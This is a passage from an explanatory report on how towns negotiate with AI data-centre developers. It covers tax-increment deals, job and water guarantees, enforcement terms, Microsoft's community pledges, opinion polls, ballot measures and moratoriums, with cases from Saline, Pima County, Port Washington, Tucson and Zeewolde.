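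Saline Township's payments come to about $6,100 per resident, which is a lot for a township that had refused the project a month earlier, but less than 1% of the $2 billion the developers spent on equipment. Pima County's $15 million is about 0.4% of the first phase's cost and a quarter of the $60 million in tax that the county expects over ten years. A modest change in how the county values the campus for tax could be worth as much as the $15 million donation.

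Port Washington's agreement is mainly a tax deal. Vantage pays upfront for new public works, and Ziehm's *$175M TIF district to help finance data center* puts the cost at $175 million. The city repays Vantage with 7% interest, which is about $12 million a year on the full sum. The repayments come only from the extra property tax that the campus generates, so the city owes nothing if the campus fails. If the campus succeeds, homeowners will probably have to wait for Neitzke's tax cut until the city has repaid Vantage.

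The city has been less careful about jobs in its publicity. The City of Port Washington gave a figure of about 330 full-time staff in one information sheet and promised more than 1,000 long-term jobs in a later one. The later figure includes jobs at the tenant, Oracle, so both could be honest forecasts. But the developer that first proposed the site had told the council that most data centres employ 50 to 100 people. A host community can write the promised number of jobs into the contract, with a penalty for any shortfall. At $10,000 a year for each missing job, a company that promised 330 and hired 100 would owe $2.3 million a year.

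For most host communities, a minimum tax payment would be worth more than a job guarantee. In the earlier example of $400 million of computers taxed at Loudoun's rate, a guaranteed minimum of $5 million a year would add about $5 million in tax revenue over five years and make the budget much easier to plan.

Limits are useful only if someone can measure and enforce them. Saline's developer promised noise "no louder than a household refrigerator", according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. That promise is hard to enforce unless the terms also give a sound level, a place to measure it and a rule for low-pitched hum. The promise to repair neighbours' wells is also hard to enforce, since it covers wells that run dry because of the data centre's operations, and someone has to prove the cause.

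Saline can enforce the judgment more strongly than an ordinary contract, because a company that breaks it is disobeying a court. The judgment also includes a fund for dismantling the site. Some residents still expect the company to break its water commitments (The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*).

Tucson's rejected draft had perhaps the best enforcement terms of all. It would have capped each site's water use, charged extra for use above the cap and added agreed damages if the overuse continued. The city could also have shut off the supply. Project Blue would have paid about $750 per acre-foot to replace the water it used, or $1.4 million a year at full size. Under Pima County's agreement, by contrast, Beale will use "commercially available means" to match its electricity with renewable energy, but there is little detail about how.

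A town can avoid some of this bargaining by setting general rules before any developer applies. Marana requires every data-centre developer to disclose its water and energy use, provide its own water supply and submit a noise study by an outside engineer. It also bans the use of drinking water for cooling. Rules like these protect a town with weak negotiators, and they let developers know the minimum terms before buying land.

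### Microsoft's promises

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published in January, makes five promises to American host communities. The company says it will:

- pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' prices
- use less water and replace more than it withdraws
- train local people for jobs
- pay its full local property tax without asking for reductions
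- fund AI training and local charities

According to Axios' *Microsoft says its data centers won't burden the locals* (2026), Microsoft's plan responds to communities that think the few jobs data centres bring are not worth higher bills and environmental damage.

The tax promise is the most valuable to a host, since abatements can remove most of the benefit. It is also easy to check. But it covers local property tax and does not rule out the state sales-tax exemptions that cost Virginia so much. All five promises apply to data centres that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, which appears to leave out buildings it rents.

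The promise on water is less useful for planning because Microsoft will publish water use by region, and a town needs to know how much a single site will use on the hottest day. In a shared power market, the promise on electricity has the same weakness as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Microsoft later signed.

Microsoft gives no target for permanent jobs. It expects more than 650 employees and contractors across its sites in Washington state, where it has built over twenty data centres around Quincy. That is around 30 per data centre, similar to the average in Georgia.

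The company also promises community advisory boards at major sites but has not said what it will spend on the programme (GeekWire). A host community can't sue over promises in a blog post, but it can copy the ones it likes into a host agreement. A company would find it awkward to refuse terms it has already promised in public.

### Polls, votes and moratoriums

In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). This comparison doesn't show whether people would object as much to a factory such as a car plant.

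In a follow-up survey, half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and only 13% mentioned tax revenue. Supporters therefore tend to favour data centres for jobs, the benefit with the least evidence behind it, and a town that approves one for that reason is likely to be disappointed.

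On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned only those above 25 MW. The limit does not apply to car or chip plants, though a chip plant would exceed it and a typical car plant would not. Some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory.

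These results probably overstate opposition in the average town, because places with an active campaign are the most likely to hold a vote. Gallup's national figure suggests the overstatement is small.

Port Washington's voters gave themselves the power to approve or reject any future tax-increment deal above $10 million, rather than banning data centres. In October, a judge dismissed a lawsuit against the rule (Schulz (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The month before, opponents of the data centre had lost a challenge to its subsidy (Schulz (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*).

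More than 100 American communities had adopted moratoriums on data centres by March 2026, and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to the newsletter Wyde. A moratorium can help a town that has no rules on noise, water or disclosure, as long as the town writes them before it ends. Maine's statewide moratorium failed because the governor vetoed it over the town of Jay.

In Zeewolde, a small Dutch town, the council approved a Meta data centre on about 410 acres of farmland in December 2021. In March 2022, a local party that opposed the project came first in the municipal election. The council could not deliver the project alone because the national government owned part of the land, and the Dutch Senate urged the government not to cooperate with the sale for the time being. Meta suspended the plan in March and abandoned it in July 2022. The council's decision was not final in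 Tucson either, where other public bodies allowed a data centre that the council had refused.
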